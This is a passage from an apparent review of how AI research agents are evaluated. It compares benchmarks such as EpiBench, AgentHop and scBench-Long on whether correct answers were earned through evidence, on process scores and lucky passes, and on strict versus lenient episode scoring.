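Yoon and colleagues' results can be used to estimate the effect of such a rule. Remarks about a time limit, effort already spent or guessing appeared in 82.0% of their trained model's wrong answers and 48.7% of its right ones. Across all 960 attempts, those shares imply that about 18% of the answers with such a remark were right, compared with 52% of the others. If the model had declined whenever it was about to make such a remark, its precision would have risen from 27% to 52%, but its accuracy would have fallen from 27% to 14%. Declining would have raised its total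 score only if each declined question earned more than about 0.18 of a mark.

Xie and colleagues reward declining to answer only when the information isn't public. In that case, an agent gets full marks for writing "not available" and explaining why, half a mark for a wide estimate with a method, and nothing for an exact figure. This tests whether an agent can recognise that no reliable source contains the number. It doesn't help an agent that has run out of time, since a blank cell still scores zero. The weaker models' main weakness was inventing exact figures, which accounted for 38% of their errors.

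In a chain of questions, declining could also prevent later mistakes. If the student's agent ran out of steps in turn 4 and guessed Mosaic's accuracy, the guess would enter its memory, and the agent could use it in turn 5. If the agent declined instead, the episode would still fail under EpiBench's rule, but the student would know which number was missing and which paper to open to find it.

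## Which measures show whether a correct answer was earned?

A correct final answer can hide an earlier mistake, whereas a blank at least shows the student where the review is incomplete. On EpiBench's hard episodes, 25 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 correct final answers came after an earlier mistake, as did all 20 of GLM-4.5V's correct final answers.

### How an agent can be right after a mistake

The agent may have corrected itself. It has no tools in the last turn, so it would have to do this from memory, for instance by rereading the Mosaic table and using 82.0 instead of its earlier answer, 83.1. Its written reasoning would then show the new number.

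Quick recoveries seem to be rare. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on questions about computer-science papers. After a model read a section of a wrong paper, its next action was to read a correct one at most 7% of the time. This figure understates recovery, because a model often has to look up a reference or a list of section headings before it can read anything else.

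Another possibility is that the last question didn't depend on the earlier answer, or that the mistake was too small to change the conclusion. A tester can check by deleting the earlier turn from the record and asking the last question again. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, do something close to this in order to train search agents. They replace one search and its results with a placeholder, leave the rest of the run alone, and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the right answer:

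Δ<sub>*t*</sub> = *S*(right answer | full record) − *S*(right answer | record without turn *t*),

where *S* is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 given the full record, and 0.5 and 0.4 without the Mosaic search. Then *S* falls from −0.16 to −0.80, and Δ is 0.64. A value near zero suggests that the search wasn't needed. But if the Lattice paper also prints Mosaic's accuracy, deleting either source alone may change little, even though the agent needs one of them.

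The model may also have learned the answer in training. Asking the question without papers or tools tests for this, though a model can also do well by using clues in the options to guess. Repeating the question with the options shuffled or removed helps to separate recall from guessing.

Dong and colleagues' published totals can't divide Gemini's 25 answers among these explanations. That would take the log of each episode and some reruns.

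### Evidence correctness and the minimality gap

Dong and colleagues report two measures of how agents reached their correct answers. Their annotators listed the figures and tables required to answer each turn. *Evidence correctness* is the share of these that the agent opened, calculated only for correctly answered turns.

Suppose the student's first question requires a figure of the blacked-out squares, the second and third each require the Lattice results table, the fourth requires the Mosaic table, and the fifth requires both tables. The agent got turn 4 wrong, so that turn drops out. The other four turns require 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 items. The agent recognised Lattice from the abstract and never opened the figure, but it opened everything else, so its evidence correctness is 4/5, or 80%. (Items opened in earlier turns presumably count, since an agent can't open anything in the last one.)

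The *minimality gap* covers only successful episodes. It is the number of tool calls the agent made divided by the number in the annotators' shortest workable list, averaged over episodes. The student's agent made seven calls, so if it had read the right row and the list had five calls, its gap would be 7/5 = 1.4. An agent that made no extra calls would score 1. PaperArena's efficiency measure takes into account which calls an agent made, while the minimality gap depends only on how many.

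These are the values over easy and hard episodes together. The number of successes is inferred from the published percentages.

| | Evidence correctness | Minimality gap | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.10% | 1.30 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 | 80.12% | 3.07 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.39% | 1.80 | 15 |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.31% | 2.60 | 3 |
| PhD experts | 86.88% | 1.01 | 80 |

Dong and colleagues take low evidence correctness as a sign of guessing or prior knowledge. That is plausible for GLM-4.5V, because it had opened less than a third of the evidence behind its correct answers. Gemini's 69% also suggests that some of its correct answers weren't earned, but the figure pools all turns and doesn't show whether the 25 last answers are among the unearned ones.

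The experts had little reason to guess, yet they opened only 87% of the listed items. They probably sometimes found the same number in a sentence or in another paper, which the measure counts as a miss. So the 14% of listed items that GPT-5.2 didn't open are no evidence that 14% of its answers were lucky.

How often agents take a valid alternative route depends on the task. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rediscover published findings by running their own experiments, and separately counted the agents that took a valid route other than the original one. Such cases were rare, but they are probably more common in literature reviews, because researchers often reprint one another's results.

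A bigger problem is that the measure gives credit for opening a table even if the agent misreads or ignores it. The student's agent misread the Mosaic table, but it gets full credit for having opened it in turn 5, where it happened to name the right winner. The measure leaves out the one turn that would expose the misreading, because the answer in that turn was wrong. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives a starker example, in which an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, never consulted it, and guessed.

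Looking only at successes also makes weak agents hard to judge. Grok's evidence correctness on easy episodes was almost the same as GPT-5.2's, at about 86%, although GPT-5.2 completed a far larger share of them. On hard episodes, Qwen3-VL Thinking had a perfect minimality gap of 1.00, based on the two episodes it completed. GLM-4.5V completed no hard episodes, so there is nothing to average, yet its published gap for them is 2.60. This is the same as its figure for easy episodes and looks like a copying error.

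### Right answers without the required papers

AgentHop avoids part of this problem by checking what the agent opened on every question, whether or not the answer was right. It has 1,011 questions with four options each. The agent starts from one paper and must follow citations to the one or two papers that contain the answer. Reading a section uses 5 points from a budget of 30, so the agent can read at most six sections.

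Park and colleagues report how often each model opened every required paper, and how often it answered correctly when it did. Combining these rates with overall accuracy gives the model's accuracy when it left at least one required paper unopened. The middle three columns below are calculated this way.

| Model | Right overall | Right after opening every required paper | Right otherwise | Share of right answers given without every paper | Right with no tools |
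|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 codex | 82.5% | 90% | 63% | 21% | 48.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.8% | 82% | 42% | 27% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 56.4% | 69% | 25% | 13% | 18.3% |

For literature agents, opening the required papers is a process measure that clearly correlates with correct answers. But codex gave a fifth of its correct answers without opening all the required papers. Prior knowledge and guessing could account for many of these, since codex answered nearly half the questions correctly with no tools, about twice the rate of blind guessing. On two-paper questions, an agent may also have opened one paper and used it to rule out the wrong options.

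The table doesn't prove that opening a paper causes the improvement, because questions whose papers are easy to find may also be easy to answer.

An agent may also open the right paper but read the wrong section. On two-paper questions, codex opened both papers 62% of the time, but opened a section containing the evidence in both only 47% of the time. Some models often fail even after opening the right papers. Kimi K2.5 correctly answered only half of the two-paper questions for which it had opened both papers.

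Question format also matters. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a system to return the right papers, the location of the evidence and the answer, and scores each part separately so that a fluent answer with no support can't count as fully correct. *Lit3R* (2026), a system for questions of the same types, found 98.9% of the required papers and 76% of the evidence. It got every multiple-choice question right but filled in only 31% of table cells correctly. The comparison is rough because the formats came with different questions, but a system can clearly get a perfect multiple-choice score without finding all the evidence, and it is much less likely to fill in a table correctly by luck.

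### Do runs that look good succeed more often?

Some testers have a model judge score the whole run, giving partial credit for sound steps. The best check on such scores is to compare them with outcomes, as *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does for agents that analyse data from individual cells. Each of the 21 tasks ends in a biological conclusion that software can mark as right or wrong. For each task, the researchers also listed the decisions that any sound analysis has to get right, such as choosing the correct comparison, and four model judges scored the runs against this list.

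Only 125 of 1,068 runs passed. The passing runs had an average process score of 75.9%, against 58.7% for the failing ones. A randomly chosen passing run has a higher process score than a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time (this probability is the AUC, where 50% is chance). But of the 106 runs in the top tenth by process score, 47 passed and 59 reached the wrong conclusion.

The four judges' scores correlated at 0.90 on average, so noisy judging doesn't explain this. The agents often found the right cell populations and signals but combined them wrongly. In one task, which only 2 of 50 runs passed, they had to decide whether any single family of signals dominated the communication between human and monkey cells. Many named the family with the largest raw count, but no family dominated once the direction of the signals and the make-up of the database were taken into account.

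A sister test on the spatial arrangement of cells in tissue gave similar results. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports average process scores of 72.2% for passing runs and 45.8% for failing ones, with an AUC of 0.79. About a third of the runs in the top tenth by process score passed.

Process scores can do better when they track how the evidence supports the answer. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 1,350 runs by five web-search agents into graphs showing how each search supported later searches or parts of the answer. Their score combines the shape of that support, how many of the question's requirements it covers, and how much the agent relied on facts it never looked up. The score's AUC, calculated separately for each agent and then averaged, was between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on the set of questions.

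On a set of hard web questions, they measured how many of each question's requirements the agent had searched for anywhere in the run. This measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.46. When they counted only the requirements along the main path of evidence to the answer, the AUC rose to 0.76. Evidence correctness might improve in the same way if it counted only the tables an answer drew on.

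Sang and colleagues also examined 100 runs where the process score and the outcome disagreed. In 68 of them, the score was high but the answer was wrong. One agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars, then built a case for him while ignoring contradictory facts. The other 32 runs reached the right answer despite a low score. Some of those agents had relied on unchecked knowledge that happened to be correct, but more had searched too much.

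An agent that searches too much may still have earned its answer. *ClawTrack* (2026) uses the label "lucky pass" for a run with a perfect task score and a process score of 0.38, in which the agent made irrelevant searches for eight turns before finding the answer. If it then read the right source, the run was wasteful, but the answer was as well supported as any other. When a single score penalizes both waste and missing support, readers can't tell which of the two occurred.

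A process score may also add little to what the tester already knows. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,255 runs in which agents wrote tests for software bugs. The tester could see what each run had cost and whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. A hidden check showed whether the test detected the bug. Only 28.8% of the tests that looked right passed the hidden check, so a good judge had many failures to catch.

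Four smaller judges improved the prediction of the hidden result so little that the gain could be due to chance. A larger one, Qwen3 32B, raised the AUC by 0.05, but simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, provided most of that gain without a judge. Telling the large judge how the visible check had turned out raised its own AUC by 0.10. Testers who want to know what a process score adds should therefore hide the visible check's result from the judge.

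### Should one mistake fail the whole episode?

The best argument for EpiBench's strict rule is that later work depends on earlier answers. If the student copies 83.1% into a comparison table, the review contains a false number even though the winner is correct. The strict rule also excludes most lucky final answers, including all 20 of GLM-4.5V's, without requiring anyone to judge the agent's reasoning.

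Marking intermediate steps works only if the tester can say what the intermediate answers should be. The spatial-biology researchers decided against marking these steps strictly, because naming them could have given away the solution or steered the agent towards it. This matters less in EpiBench, because the student's questions already set out the steps.

The argument against the rule is that it scores a harmless slip the same as a complete failure. The student's agent, which misread one number, gets the same zero as an agent that opened the wrong paper and got all five answers wrong. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) reports that Gemini Deep Research and GPT-5 Pro gave fully correct answers about equally often, on 66.1% and 65.2% of questions, but Gemini's answer was completely wrong on 10.0% and GPT-5 Pro's on 14.1%. A single pass rate can hide that difference, which would matter to a user who can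 repair a partly wrong answer.

Research agents often reach a correct answer despite making mistakes. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts check 2,790 research runs for errors, and 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one. They counted false or unsupported judgments that affected the path to the answer, but not failed searches or mistakes the agent corrected. Marking all these runs as failures would be too harsh for a reader who needs only the answer, but reasonable for one who will reuse the steps.

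Passing every turn doesn't prove that the agent earned every answer, since it can also guess or remember intermediate answers. A tester could also require the agent to open all the listed evidence, but many successful expert episodes would then fail. On hard episodes, experts opened 88% of the items behind their correct answers. If each of the roughly 5.4 answers in an episode needed one item, and misses were independent, experts would meet this requirement in only about half of their successful episodes. Their success rate would fall from 81% to around 41%, mostly because they found good evidence in places the annotators hadn't listed.

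A more lenient rule would fail an episode only if correcting the early mistake would change something the user relies on. The student's run would pass for a user who wants the winner's name but fail for one who wants the margin. To apply this rule, testers would have to record which earlier answers each answer depends on and rerun the later turns with the correction.

### Choosing a score for the job

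Separate scores for finding papers and for using them are more useful than a total score for deciding what to fix. In AgentHop, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.5% overall and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.6%. On two-paper questions, Opus opened both papers 78% of the time and Sonnet 60%, but when they had both papers, Sonnet was right more often (89% against 86%). Better search would probably help Sonnet more than Opus. The difference in accuracy is less certain, because Sonnet may have opened both papers only on the easier questions.

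The strict rate on the same episodes is a better basis for comparing agents than a process score, which partly rewards style. On scBench-Long, Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher process score in one agent program than in another but passed fewer runs (13 of 63, compared with 16). LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* therefore recommends grading the final answer for published results and using process scores for diagnosis.

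Reporting how many successes look unearned is still useful because agents differ. *AgentLens* (2026) classed between 0.5% and 23.2% of coding agents' successes as lucky, depending on the model. One of the two most common kinds of lucky pass was a partial fix that the visible tests were too weak to catch. Ten tasks produced 63% of the lucky passes, so testers could start by checking those.

A reviewer deciding how much of an agent's work to check needs to know where errors are likely. GPT-5.2 made about 1.1 mistakes per hard EpiBench episode, but that average doesn't identify which of the five or six answers are likely to be wrong. The agent's log can help the reviewer choose which answers to check first. In AgentHop, codex left at least one required paper unopened on 27% of the questions, and those questions account for 58% of its wrong answers.

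A real user has no list of required papers, so the saving would be smaller in practice. But the user can see whether the agent opened the papers it cites, and can first check the numbers from those it didn't open. The other numbers still need checking if they matter, because codex was wrong on one question in ten even after opening everything it needed.
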